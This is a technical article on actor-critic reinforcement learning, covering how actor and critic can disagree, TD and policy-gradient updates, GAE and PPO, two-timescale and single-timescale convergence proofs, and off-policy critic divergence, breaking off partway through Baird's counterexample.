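# Disagreement between actor and critic in reinforcement learning agents

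## What the actor and the critic each learn

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An actor-critic agent splits that work between two learned components. The actor is the agent's policy, which maps the current situation to an action or to a probability for each available action. The critic estimates how much reward will follow, and the training procedure uses that estimate to adjust the actor. Both learn from the same reward signal, but they can still disagree. For example, the actor can put most of its probability on an action to which the critic assigns a low value, or the critic can predict far more reward than the actor collects.

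The actor-critic design dates from 1983, when Barto, Sutton and Anderson described a system of two simple adaptive units that learned to balance a pole on a movable cart by pushing the cart (*Neuronlike Adaptive Elements That Can Solve Difficult Learning Control Problems*). One unit chose the pushes. The system's only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell past a critical angle or the cart hit the end of its track (Barto, Sutton and Watkins, *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*). The second unit, the adaptive critic, learned to turn that rare signal into an evaluation of every push.

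Disagreement between actor and critic matters in practice because an actor trained on a faulty critic learns faulty behaviour. It also raises the question of whether such an agent can act against its own evaluation. Philosophers have long asked this about people, who sometimes do one thing while judging another better. Answering it requires a clear account of what the critic evaluates, which isn't obvious from its name.

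### States, returns and values

At every time step an agent observes a state (for the cart and pole, roughly their positions and speeds), takes an action (a push to the left or the right) and receives a reward, which is just a number. Take the reward to be −1 when the pole falls and 0 at every other step. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, shrinking the later ones:

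return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.95, a fall on the next step gives a return of −1, and a fall on the tenth step gives about −0.63.

For a fixed policy, the state value V(s) is the expected return if the agent follows that policy from state s. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s, even if the policy would rarely choose it, and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference between them, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) describes the advantage as a measure of whether an action is better or worse than the policy's default behaviour. Since V(s) is the average of the Q values in state s, weighted by how often the policy chooses each action, the advantages in that state average to zero with the same weights.

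Each of these quantities is defined for a particular policy, which in the basic actor-critic design is the actor's current one. The critic therefore learns to predict how well the current actor will do from here, clumsy pushes included, and its target moves whenever training changes the actor. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, derives the critic's learning rule by assuming a fixed policy, but concedes that this covers only part of the problem, since the purpose of reinforcement learning is to change the policy. In the pole-balancing system, the actor and critic changed at the same time. Bhatnagar, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Natural-Gradient Actor-Critic Algorithms*, describe such methods as online approximations to policy iteration. That older procedure alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, whereas an actor-critic agent starts improving the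 policy long before it has finished evaluating it.

### How the critic learns

The critic could wait for the full return and correct its estimate afterwards, but that might take a very long time. Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses a shortcut. If the critic's estimates were right, the value of a state would equal, on average, the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The TD error measures how far one step of experience departs from that:

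δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the next state. Suppose the critic gives the present state of the cart and pole a value of −0.30. The agent pushes left, the pole stays up, and the critic gives the new state −0.50. With γ = 0.95 the TD error is 0 − 0.475 + 0.30 = −0.175: things have gone worse than the critic predicted. The update moves V(s) a fraction of the way towards the new evidence. At a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for the first state drops to about −0.32. When the critic is a neural network with weights w, the same correction goes through the gradient of its output:

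w ← w + αδ∇V(s)

with α as the learning rate.

The rule can improve the estimate even though it corrects one guess with another. Barto explains that the target is slightly better informed than the old estimate because it includes one real observation, the reward.

He also traces how the corrections spread, using the example of a monkey that must reach for food, pick it up and bring it to its mouth. The only reward, worth 1, comes when the monkey tastes the food, and the critic's estimates all start at zero. On the first success, the TD error is 1 at the taste and 0 before it, so the critic raises its estimate for the moment just before the taste. On the next success, a positive TD error appears one step earlier, where the estimate rises from zero to a positive value, and the error at the taste shrinks. Over many trials, the errors move back towards the start of the sequence. They disappear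 once the critic predicts every step correctly and the actor always produces the right movements.

A critic that learns Q works in much the same way, with r + γQ(s′,a′) as its target. Here a′ is the action the actor would take in the next state, so the critic's target depends explicitly on the actor's behaviour.

### How the actor learns

Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, gave the policy a function approximator of its own, independent of the value function, and adjusted it along the gradient of expected reward. In its common form the actor's update is

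θ ← θ + βA(s,a)∇log π(a|s)

where θ stands for the actor's parameters, β for its learning rate and π(a|s) for the probability it gives to action a in state s. The gradient term points in the direction that makes a more probable. A positive advantage moves the actor that way, and a negative one moves it back.

The agent has to estimate the true advantage, and the simplest estimate is the TD error. Schulman and colleagues show that the TD error equals the advantage on average if V is exactly right. Errors in V generally bias the actor's gradient. Barto's version of the architecture uses the TD error both to correct the critic's prediction and to strengthen or weaken the actor's tendency to repeat the action it has just taken.

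In a small example of the policy gradient, a state offers two actions, left and right, and either one ends the episode. The critic's action values, 1 for left and 3 for right, are correct. The actor picks right with probability 0.2, so the state's value is V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Actor's probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Critic's Q | 1 | 3 |
| Advantage | −0.4 | +1.6 |
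| Shortfall if the actor takes it | 2 | 0 |

The last row is the actor shortfall, which is the critic's highest Q in the state minus the Q of the action the actor takes. Averaged over the actor's choices, it is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6. This equals the advantage of the action right because the average shortfall is the highest Q minus V, which is the advantage of the best action.

A softmax actor stores a preference number for each action and gets the probabilities by exponentiating these numbers and scaling the results to sum to 1. The average gradient for each preference is the action's probability times its advantage, which is 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32 for right and 0.8 × (−0.4) = −0.32 for left. A step of size 1 adds these gradients to the preferences. This shifts the gap between the two preferences by 0.64 in favour of right and raises the probability of right from 0.2 to about 0.32 (it matches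 the gradient only by coincidence). Ten such steps raise the probability to about 0.97 and cut the average shortfall to about 0.06.

The actor learns from the disagreement. If the two actions had equal Q values, both advantages would be zero and the actor would not change. Disagreement with the critic's ranking halfway through training is normal for an actor that still has something to learn.

The actor can learn slowly even when it disagrees strongly with the critic. The shift in the preference gap is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing right. If the actor chooses right only once in a hundred times, its average shortfall is 1.98, close to the maximum of 2, but one step of the same size raises p only from 0.0100 to about 0.0104. A softmax actor that strongly prefers the wrong action can keep choosing it for a long time, even with a perfect critic.

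Where actions are continuous, such as the torque on a robot's joint, an agent cannot list them all and compare. Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-Functions*, set out the usual remedy, which they credit to Silver and colleagues (2014). The actor outputs a single action μ(s), and training moves that action uphill on the critic's Q. The gradient is a product of two slopes:

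∇Q(s,a) with respect to the action, at a = μ(s) × ∇μ(s) with respect to the actor's parameters

If the critic's estimate for some state is Q = 3 − (a − 2)², it has a single peak of 3 at a = 2. An actor that outputs 0.5 gets a Q of 0.75, a shortfall of 2.25 from the peak. The slope there is 3, so moving the action by a tenth of the slope takes it to 0.8 and reduces the shortfall to 1.44. Repeating such steps eventually brings the actor to the peak. If the estimate has several peaks, the actor may stop at the nearest one, even if it isn't the highest, because the slope is zero at every peak. Jain and colleagues find such estimates in tasks where some ranges of action are unsafe. Researchers can measure the remaining shortfall by holding the critic fixed.

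### What a critic can and cannot rank

In the two-action example, the critic estimates Q, so it ranks the actions, with right above left. Many agents have a critic that estimates only V, which ranks states. Such a critic can rate an upright pole above a toppling one, but it gives the two-action state a single value, 1.4, which is consistent with more than one ranking of the actions. If left were worth 1.6 and right 0.6, the state's value would still be 1.4 under the same action probabilities.

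A state-value critic helps to judge an action only after the agent has taken it. Once the agent reaches a new state, the TD error gives a noisy estimate of that action's advantage, but no comparable estimate for the actions it didn't take. To rank the actions beforehand, the agent would also need a model of the rewards and next states that each one leads to. V alone gives no ranking for the actor to depart from, so actor shortfall has a literal meaning only when the agent has an action-value critic, or a state-value critic together with such a model.

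### Generalized advantage estimation and PPO

The TD error looks one step ahead. Schulman and colleagues' generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the TD errors of later steps too, with shrinking weights:

Â = δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the critic. At λ = 0, only the first TD error remains, which has low variance but passes the critic's errors into the actor's gradient. At λ = 1, the critic's later estimates cancel out of the sum, leaving the discounted rewards the agent collected minus V(s). This estimate is noisy but adds no bias, however inaccurate V is. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than noise, because more data averages out noise, while a biased gradient can lead to a poor policy even with unlimited data.

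The claim about λ = 1 holds in the two-action example even if the critic estimates the state's value at 5 instead of the correct 1.4. A sample of right then falls 2 short of the critic's estimate (3 − 5 = −2) and shifts the preference gap by 3.2 towards left, which is the wrong direction. A sample of left falls 4 short (1 − 5 = −4) and shifts the gap by 1.6 towards right. Left comes up four times as often, so the average shift is 0.8 × 1.6 − 0.2 × 3.2 = 0.64 towards right, the same as with the correct value, although the individual steps vary far more.

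A value estimate used only as this kind of reference point is called a baseline. Sutton and Barto (2018) do not call it a critic, in a textbook passage quoted in the lecture slides *Being Actor-Critic*. They reserve that word for a value function used in bootstrapping, which means correcting one state's estimate using the estimates of later states, because only then does the quality of the value function bias what the agent learns. *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) counts both arrangements as actor-critic but draws the same practical distinction: even a bad estimate can be useful as a baseline, whereas an actor that optimises against a bad estimate may end up with a bad policy.

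Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, combines these pieces in a loop. The algorithm runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps and computes an advantage estimate for each step, typically with GAE. It then makes several passes over the batch, using the advantages to improve the actor and fitting the critic's V to its targets by squared error, before discarding the batch and collecting a new one. If the actor and critic share a network, one combined loss trains both.

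Repeated passes create a difficulty, because after the first small update the batch no longer comes from the policy in training. PPO tracks the ratio ρ between the probability that the new policy gives an action and the probability that the old policy gave it, and it maximises the average of

min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â)

where clip holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is often 0.2. Beyond those limits the actor gains nothing by moving further in the direction that the advantage favours. In the two-action example, samples of right stop pushing once its probability passes 0.24, and samples of left stop once left has fallen from 0.8 to 0.64. Schulman and colleagues tested the effect on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same procedure with no clip or other penalty averaged −0.39,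 below the random policy, mostly because of a very bad result on one task.

### Shortfall, critic error and old data

"Disagreement" between an actor and its critic can mean several things, and what a piece of evidence can show depends on the meaning.

Actor shortfall compares the actor with the critic's own numbers. For a deterministic actor it is

max over a of Q(s,a) − Q(s,μ(s))

which is never negative, and which needs no knowledge of how the world really works. It comes closest to the everyday idea of failing to do what one rates best. Whether it counts as an agent's disagreement with itself depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the agent. Barto warned against identifying the actor with a whole animal: in his picture the critic is inside the animal too, and it may be one of many.

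Critic error is the difference between the critic's estimate and the average return that the actor's policy actually earns. In the two-action example, if right is actually worth 0 but the critic still values it at 3, the critic puts the state's value at 1.4, while the actor earns 0.8 on average. The critic's values are the same as before, so the average policy-gradient step again raises the probability of right to about 0.32. The shortfall falls from 1.6 to about 1.36, so the actor and critic agree more, but the actor's real return drops from 0.8 to about 0.68.

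If the critic overestimates an action's value, the error tends to correct itself, because the actor takes that action more often and the critic learns from the poor results. An underestimate is harder to correct. If the action "right" is worth 3 and the critic values it at 0, the actor learns to avoid it, and the agent stops collecting the experience that would correct the critic. Pfau and Vinyals describe this loop, in which a wrong value function produces a policy that never explores enough to improve the value function.

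The age of the data also affects what the critic learns. In standard terminology, an on-policy method learns about the policy that gathers the data, and an off-policy method learns about one policy from data that another gathered (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). The other policy is often an earlier version of the same actor. In the two-action state, a batch collected when the actor chose right 20 per cent of the time has an average return of about 1.4. After one update, the actor chooses right 32 per cent of the time and earns about 1.64, so a state-value critic fitted to the old batch without correction already underestimates the state's value.

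Action values can also change when the actor is updated. In the two-action state they stay at 1 and 3, because the episode ends there and the actor has no further choices to make. But the value of an action that leads to this state does change. If that action gives no immediate reward and γ is 0.9, its Q was 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26 before the update and is about 1.48 after it, although the environment has not changed.

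A Q critic can reuse old experience if it computes its targets with the actions the current actor would take. But as Pfau and Vinyals point out, the actor cannot reuse the critic's past gradients, because they applied to different actions. In PPO the data is at most a few passes old. It can be older in large training systems that gather experience on many machines at once. Engineers call this delay, measured in updates, the policy lag.

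## Convergence proofs with two learning speeds

Each update to the actor changes the critic's target, so the actor learns from an estimate that lags behind its current policy. The classical convergence proofs for actor-critic learning handle this by having the actor learn far more slowly than the critic, which is called two-timescale learning. They show that the critic error caused by the changing actor shrinks to zero. They give much weaker guarantees about whether the actor ends up choosing the actions the critic rates highest, or whether either of them ends up correct.

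### Why a slow actor helps

Suppose each critic update closes a fraction α of the gap between the critic's estimate and its target, and each actor update moves the target by β. The gap settles at β/α, where the two movements cancel. With α and β both at 0.1, the gap is 1, and lowering β to 0.001 reduces it to 0.01. As β/α goes to zero, so does the gap.

A stochastic approximation algorithm solves an equation through many small, noisy corrections, and TD learning is one example. Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, analysed two coupled algorithms of this kind running at different speeds. In the same year Borkar and Konda (1997), in *The actor-critic algorithm as multi-time-scale stochastic approximation*, fitted the actor-critic design of Barto and colleagues into that framework. Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin (2022), in *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?*, list five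 conditions on the step sizes for a proof of this kind. Two of them deal with the fact that their algorithm updates one state at a time. The other three are standard, and for a critic with step sizes αₜ and a slower actor with step sizes βₜ, they are

Σαₜ = Σβₜ = ∞

Σ(αₜ² + βₜ²) < ∞

βₜ/αₜ → 0

The first condition lets both parts move as far as they need to from any starting point. The second makes the steps shrink fast enough for the noise to die out. The third makes the slow part's steps shrink faster than the fast part's, though the ratio between them can grow very gradually. For example, step sizes of log(t + 2)/(t + 2) for the fast part and 1/(t + 1) for the slow part meet all three conditions, but after a million updates the fast part's steps are only about 14 times as large as the slow part's.

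The proof then replaces the noisy updates with a differential equation, which the parameters follow over a long run because the noise averages out over many small steps. On the critic's timescale the actor hardly moves, so the critic's weights move towards w\*(θ), their resting point for the current actor θ. On the actor's timescale the critic has already converged, so the analysis can substitute w\*(θ) for the critic's weights and study the actor alone. Researchers are still reworking the underlying theorem. Vidyasagar (2026), in *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, analyses Borkar's algorithm with martingales, a tool from probability theory, instead of differential equations.

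### Which critic errors matter to the actor

A critic that has converged may still be wrong, because it can represent only some value functions. Konda and Tsitsiklis (1999) studied a linear critic, which estimates values as a weighted sum of fixed features and learns only the weights. They found that the choice of actor determines what the features should be able to represent.

The policy gradient is the average of Q(s,a)∇log π(a|s). Each component of ∇log π(a|s) is a function of state and action, the derivative of log π with respect to one actor parameter. Q affects the gradient only through its average product with these functions, so any part of Q that is uncorrelated with all of them has no effect. If the critic's features include these functions (compatible features) and the critic fits Q by least squares over the states and actions the actor visits, the actor gets the exact gradient.

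In the earlier two-action state, left is worth 1, right is worth 3 and the actor picks right with probability 0.2. If the actor's only parameter is the gap between the two preferences, the derivative of log π is 0.8 for right and −0.2 for left. Multiplying this derivative by 2 gives the best fit to Q, with estimates of +1.6 for right and −0.4 for left. These equal the two advantages, so the compatible critic recovers them without using the state's value.

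With several states, the same critic can rank actions wrongly. Suppose two equally common states share the one parameter, and the actor chooses each action half the time. In the first state right is worth 4 more than left, and in the second it is worth 2 less. The compatible critic can express only one gap for both states, and the best fit is the average, 1. It therefore ranks right above left in the second state, where left is better. The actor's gradient is still exactly correct, because changing the shared parameter makes right more likely in both states or in neither. This critic is good enough to train the actor, but using it to measure the actor's shortfall in the second state would be misleading.

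In their later journal paper, *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Konda and Tsitsiklis describe compatible features as the ideal and prove two convergence results for TD critics. Proofs for approximating critics and actors usually show that the actor approaches a stationary point, where the gradient of expected reward is zero (or close to zero, if the critic's features are inadequate). A stationary point need not be the best policy. In the two-action state, an actor that picks right once in a hundred times has a gradient of 0.0198 for one preference and −0.0198 for the other, so the gradient's squared length is about 0.0008. This actor would satisfy a theorem's guarantee of a squared gradient below 0.001, although its shortfall is 1.98 out of a possible 2.

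### How fast the critic catches up

The classical theorems describe what happens after infinitely many updates. *A Finite-Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor-Critic Methods* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) bounds the error after a finite number t. The agent learns from one unbroken stream of experience, updating the actor and a linear critic once per step. It maximizes long-run average reward, so the critic predicts how far the rewards following a state will exceed that average. The step sizes shrink as 1/t^σ for the actor and 1/t^ν for the critic, with σ larger than ν.

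The bound on the critic's squared distance from its resting point, averaged over training, has three terms:

O(1/t^(1−ν)) + O(log t / t^ν) + O(1/t^(2(σ−ν)))

The first term comes from the critic's starting error. The second comes from noise, including the correlation between successive states in one stream. The third comes from the actor's drift. As in the simple calculation above, the critic trails by about β/α, which is 1/t^(σ−ν) here, and squaring that gives the third term.

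With σ = 0.6 and ν = 0.4, the terms fall as 1/t^0.6, log t/t^0.4 and 1/t^0.4. Drift and noise then shrink at the same rate, apart from the logarithm. The bound on the actor's squared gradient adds a term, 1/t^(1−σ), because an actor with tiny steps improves slowly. The table shows the trade-off between these terms as σ varies, omitting logarithms and constants.

| σ | ν | Actor's own progress | Critic's noise | Actor's drift | Steps needed to cut the slowest term tenfold |
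|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1/t^0.5 | 1/t^0.4 | 1/t^0.2 | 100,000 times as many |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1/t^0.4 | 1/t^0.4 | 1/t^0.4 | about 316 times as many |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 1/t^0.1 | 1/t^0.4 | 1/t | 10 billion times as many |

Wu and colleagues chose the settings in the middle row, which bring the squared gradient down to ε, plus an allowance for error from the critic's features, in about ε^(−2.5) steps. Earlier analyses that re-estimated the critic from scratch before every actor update needed about ε^(−4) samples. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 100,000 steps compared with 100 million samples. Keeping the old critic reduces the number of samples needed because it is still nearly right when the policy has changed only slightly.

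The finite-time bound covers the best policy encountered during the run, which may not be the last. The critic's step sizes of 1/t^0.4 shrink too slowly for the sum of their squares to be finite, as the older theorem requires, so the bound and the theorem don't both apply to the same run. The bound also includes an error term for the limits of the critic's features, which does not shrink with more data. If no setting of the critic's weights describes the true values, some error remains even as the weights converge.

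### When the critic is the slow part

Bhatnagar and colleagues reversed the speeds and called the result critic-actor. The critic now changes so slowly that the actor can settle on the actions that look best under the critic's current values. The critic then moves a little towards the value of those actions. This procedure approximates value iteration, the standard method that repeatedly sets each state's value to the highest available sum of reward and discounted next-state value. The usual order approximates policy iteration.

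The reversal also changes how the actor and critic are likely to disagree during training. With a slow actor, the critic evaluates the current policy well, but the actor may still be far from choosing the actions the critic scores highest. If the critic is the slow one, the actor's choices score close to the best available in the critic's one-step comparisons, but the values behind those comparisons may be badly out of date.

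Bhatnagar and colleagues prove that critic-actor comes as close to the best policy as one likes when the agent stores a separate entry for every state and action. The remaining gap comes from a cap on the actor's preferences, which stops any action's probability from reaching 0 or 1, and raising the cap shrinks the gap. In the two-action state, capping the preferences between −2 and 2 leaves the worse action with a probability of 0.018, which causes a shortfall of about 0.04. In their simulations, critic-actor matched actor-critic in both accuracy and computing effort.

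Panda and Bhatnagar (2024), in *Two-Timescale Critic-Actor for Average Reward MDPs with Function Approximation*, extended the reversed order to linear critics. They prove that the critic's mean squared error falls to ε in a number of samples arbitrarily close to the order of ε^(−2), and that the learning process stays stable and converges. A slow actor is therefore one way to get a convergence proof, but it isn't required.

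### Proofs for a single speed

Most working systems update the actor and critic at comparable speeds. Di Castro and Meir gave an early convergence proof for this case in *A Convergent Online Single Time Scale Actor Critic Algorithm* (2010). They proved convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on the algorithm's settings.

Fu, Yang and Wang (2020) point out in *Single-Timescale Actor-Critic Provably Finds Globally Optimal Policy* that in this setting the critic never finishes evaluating the actor, so the actor's update direction stays biased throughout training. Discounting limits the critic's error, because each of their critic updates multiplies the distance to the current policy's true values by at most γ. If every actor update moves those values by at most d, the error settles no higher than γd/(1 − γ), or 19d at γ = 0.95. Smaller policy changes mean a smaller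 error. Fu and colleagues show that after K updates the policy falls short of the best one by an amount of order 1/√K, and they prove a similar rate for suitably built deep networks.

In May 2026, Hamza and Chen (2026), in *Achieving ε⁻² Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions*, published a proof that treats actor shortfall and critic error as separate terms. They store Q in a table and gather all data with a fixed exploratory policy. At each step the actor moves a fraction β of the way towards a target policy computed from the critic's Q. Let D be the largest gap, over all states and actions, between the best achievable Q and the true Q of the current policy. Then

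new D ≤ (1 − β(1 − γ))D + (2β/(1 − γ))E + (β/(1 − γ))χ

Hamza and Chen call the first term actor drift, meaning the actor's steady pull towards the best policy. Wu and colleagues use "drift" in a different sense in their bound. The second term, the critic coupling error, depends on E, the largest critic error in the table. The third term is the temperature error. The temperature sets how much probability the target policy gives to actions other than the one the critic rates highest. χ equals γ times the target policy's expected shortfall in the next state, for the worst starting state and action.

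If E and χ stopped shrinking, the inequality would allow D to settle as high as (2E + χ)/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.9, a critic error of 0.01 could then account for a loss of up to 2, on a scale where returns range from 0 to 10. Actual losses may be far smaller, but when the agent looks far ahead, a small critic error does not prove that the actor is nearly optimal.

The rest of the proof bounds the critic's error in a similar way and shows that the actor and critic each correct their own errors faster than the other introduces new ones. This works only if the ratio of the actor's step size to the critic's stays below a threshold that depends on the task. "Single-timescale" means only that this ratio can stay constant instead of going to zero.

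Hamza and Chen prove that the final policy reaches an error of ε after about ε^(−2) samples, but the constants are enormous. Even the more efficient version has a factor of 1/(1 − γ)^14, which is 10^14 at γ = 0.9. Hamza and Chen think this dependence can probably be improved. The result describes how the need for data grows as ε shrinks, but it isn't useful for planning a training run.

### Shortfall that remains after convergence

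In many agents, training adds an entropy bonus to the reward. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability across actions, so the bonus rewards the actor for continuing to try different ones. If the bonus is the temperature τ times the entropy, the best policy for the combined objective gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ).

With Q values of 1 and 3 and a temperature of 1, the actor picks the better action with probability

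e³/(e¹ + e³) ≈ 0.88

The actor picks the worse action the other 12 per cent of the time and loses 2 each time, so its average shortfall is about 0.24. More training won't reduce this shortfall. The actor earns 2.76 on average plus an entropy bonus of 0.37, for a total of 3.13, while an actor that always chose the better action would earn 3 and no bonus.

The actor falls short of the critic's highest Q but maximizes the combined objective, so whether this counts as disagreement depends on which objective is used to judge it. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the shortfall to about 0.04. Hamza and Chen can make their temperature error vanish only by lowering the temperature during training or setting it to zero from the start. An experimenter who measures a steady shortfall in a trained agent should work out how much of it the bonus explains before looking for a failure of learning.

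### Agreement on a bad policy

The opposite case is an actor and critic that no longer change each other but are both wrong. Gözel (2026) constructed an example that can be solved exactly in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*. The agent observes and controls one quantity, v, while a second quantity that it can't observe keeps disturbing v. The agent incurs a penalty when v moves away from zero and another for the effort of control. Its policy is to push back in proportion to v, with a strength k called the gain, and it adds some random exploration during learning.

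The best memoryless policy, which responds only to the current observation, has a gain of 1.649 and a cost of 0.2196, only 10.4 per cent higher than that of an ideal controller that uses the whole history of observations. But the combined learning process settles at a gain of 24.79. At that gain, the critic is at its TD fixed point and the actor's average update is zero, but the policy's cost is 0.2964, 35 per cent higher than that of the best memoryless policy.

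The critic causes the error, although its features have the right form because the future cost is quadratic and the critic fits a quadratic in v. The hidden quantity keeps replacing the movement that the controller removes, so v appears to wander and stay wherever it goes. Because the critic doesn't observe the hidden quantity, it greatly overestimates the future cost of large values of v. At the best gain, it estimates the cost function's curvature as 16.7, when the true figure is 1.11. The actor therefore corrects v more strongly, until the cost of control offsets the overestimate. A critic that observed the full state would leave the actor at the best gain.

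Gözel started six simulated agents at the best gain, and all six moved away from it. After 1.2 million steps they had reached about 4.82, short of the 6.02 that the averaged equations predict. They lagged because the critic was trailing its moving resting point, the effect that two-timescale theory describes. The study shows that the average update is zero at 24.79 and that the agents move in that direction, but it doesn't prove that learning eventually gets there.

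Relying less on the critic removes most of the problem. In generalized advantage estimation, a higher λ gives more weight to observed rewards. Raising λ to 0.999 moves the resting point to a gain of 1.55 and a cost of 0.2198, with almost all of the improvement coming between 0.95 and 0.99. PPO agents with neural networks behaved similarly over 10 million steps, with a median cost of 0.3175 at λ = 0.9 and 0.2338 at λ = 0.99. Giving the networks the last 32 observations, which contain enough information to estimate the hidden quantity, made little difference at either setting.

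Gözel had suspected that fading exploration was the cause and, before running the test, registered a prediction that agents with a fixed amount of exploration would keep the good policy at λ = 0.9. None of the five did. The deep-network evidence covers one family of tasks and one algorithm, so it doesn't show how common such resting points are. But the exact solution does show that an actor and critic can agree when both are wrong.

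### What deep networks change

The proof of Wu and colleagues needs the critic to have exactly one resting point for each policy, and needs that point to move only slightly when the policy does. Fixed linear features make this possible, through a condition on the matrix

A = E[φ(s)(φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀ]

where φ(s) is the list of features for state s. If A is negative definite for every policy, the average critic update always pulls the weights towards a single point. A deep network learns its features during training, so no fixed matrix of this kind governs its updates and several resting points may exist. Bhatnagar and colleagues note that the slow actor's theoretical advantage, an almost linear problem for the critic, disappears once the critic is a neural network.

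Deep agents depart from other assumptions too. Many keep their learning rates constant or adapt them by rules that don't satisfy the classical conditions. The deep actor-critic algorithm TD3 approximates a slow actor by updating it less often than the critic, but a fixed ratio of updates doesn't make the actor's relative speed go to zero. If the actor and critic share a network, as PPO allows, an actor update changes the critic's estimates directly, so setting different learning rates no longer ensures that the two change at different speeds.

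Wu and colleagues also assume a finite set of actions and an upper limit on the size of ∇log π. An actor that adds Gaussian noise to a continuous action has no such limit, because the gradient grows with the sampled noise. The gradient's typical size also rises tenfold if the noise variance falls to a hundredth of its value. Their proof further requires the influence of the agent's starting state to fade at a common minimum rate under every policy. Hamza and Chen criticise assumptions of this type as circular, because checking them requires knowing which policies the algorithm will produce. Their own analysis avoids the problem only in the tabular case.

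The deep-network theorem of Fu and colleagues doesn't close the gap either. It applies to overparameterised networks with a suitable architecture, and most practical networks haven't been checked against these requirements. Even for a linear critic, the condition on A can fail when the data comes from a policy other than the current one, because the average that defines A weights each state by how often the current policy visits it.

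## How learning from another policy's data can make the critic diverge

When a critic learns from another policy's data, its estimates can grow without limit, even in a problem where every true value is zero. Sutton and Barto attribute this to the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, which they call the deadly triad. Function approximation uses one set of weights to produce the values of many states, so correcting one estimate changes others. Bootstrapping makes the critic's own estimate of the next state's value part of its target. With off-policy data, the critic may rarely train on the states that would expose its mistakes.

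### Two states and one weight

van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, illustrate the problem with an example that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy devised in 1997. A critic has a single weight, w, and values two states at w and 2w. The first state always leads to the second. All rewards are 0, so w = 0 gives exactly the right values.

Suppose the critic trains only on the transition from the first state to the second. The TD error is γ2w − w, or (2γ − 1)w, and the update is

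w ← (1 + α(2γ − 1))w

With α = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and a starting weight of 1, the first TD error is 0.98, which raises w to 1.098. The same update also raises the second state's value from 2 to 2.196, so the next TD error is larger, at about 1.08. Every update multiplies w by 1.098, and after 100 updates it has grown about 11,500-fold. This growth occurs whenever γ is above 0.5, and a smaller learning rate only slows it. From a starting weight of −1, the estimates diverge just as fast in the negative direction.

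Removing any one ingredient stops the divergence. If the critic stored the two values separately, the first would converge to 1.98, which is wrong but finite. If the critic learned from complete returns instead of its own estimates, the target would be 0 and each update would multiply w by 0.9.

On-policy data would also work, because an agent that enters the second state also has to leave it. Suppose each step there has a 90 per cent chance of leading back to the same state and a 10 per cent chance of ending the episode. The average TD error in the second state is then 0.99 × 0.9 × 2w − 2w = −0.218w. Because that state's value is 2w, the push on w is twice the error, or −0.436w. The agent spends an average of ten steps in the second state for every step in the first. The table shows the average push on w for each update of the first state, before multiplying by the learning rate.

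| Training data | From the first state | From the second state | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| First transition only | +0.98w | 0 | +0.98w |
| Both states equally often | +0.98w | −0.44w | +0.54w |
| States as often as the policy visits them | +0.98w | −4.36w | −3.38w |

w still diverges when both states are sampled equally often. In this example, the matrix A from the convergence proofs is a single number with the same sign as the net push divided by w. The proofs require A to be negative, which is true only with the on-policy data.

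Off-policy methods often use importance sampling, which multiplies each update by the probability of the action under the policy being learned, divided by its probability under the policy that gathered the data. This doesn't help with the first transition, because the first state offers only one action and the ratio is therefore 1. These single-action ratios correct for the choice of action but not for how often each state appears in the data.

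According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), such divergence occurs because bootstrapping methods typically don't minimise a fixed objective. The TD update treats its target as a constant, even though changing w also changes the target. Gradient-TD methods account for this change. In the two-state case, they would minimise (0.98w)², which pulls w to zero. They converge for linear critics under standard conditions, but van Hasselt and colleagues noted in 2018 that practitioners had not widely adopted such remedies and that most had not been extended to nonlinear critics.

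The guarantee that a critic converges with on-policy data applies to linear critics, not to all critics. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) cites an example in which on-policy training diverges.

### Baird's counterexample

Baird showed in 1995 that a critic can diverge even if it has more weights than in the two-state case and is trained on every state. The version of his example in Sutton and Barto's textbook has seven states and eight weights, and again all rewards are 0. One action leads to the seventh state, and the other leads to one of the first six at random. The policy that gathers the data chooses the first action one time in seven, so the data covers all seven states equally. The critic evaluates a different policy, which always chooses the first action and so stays in the seventh state once it gets there.

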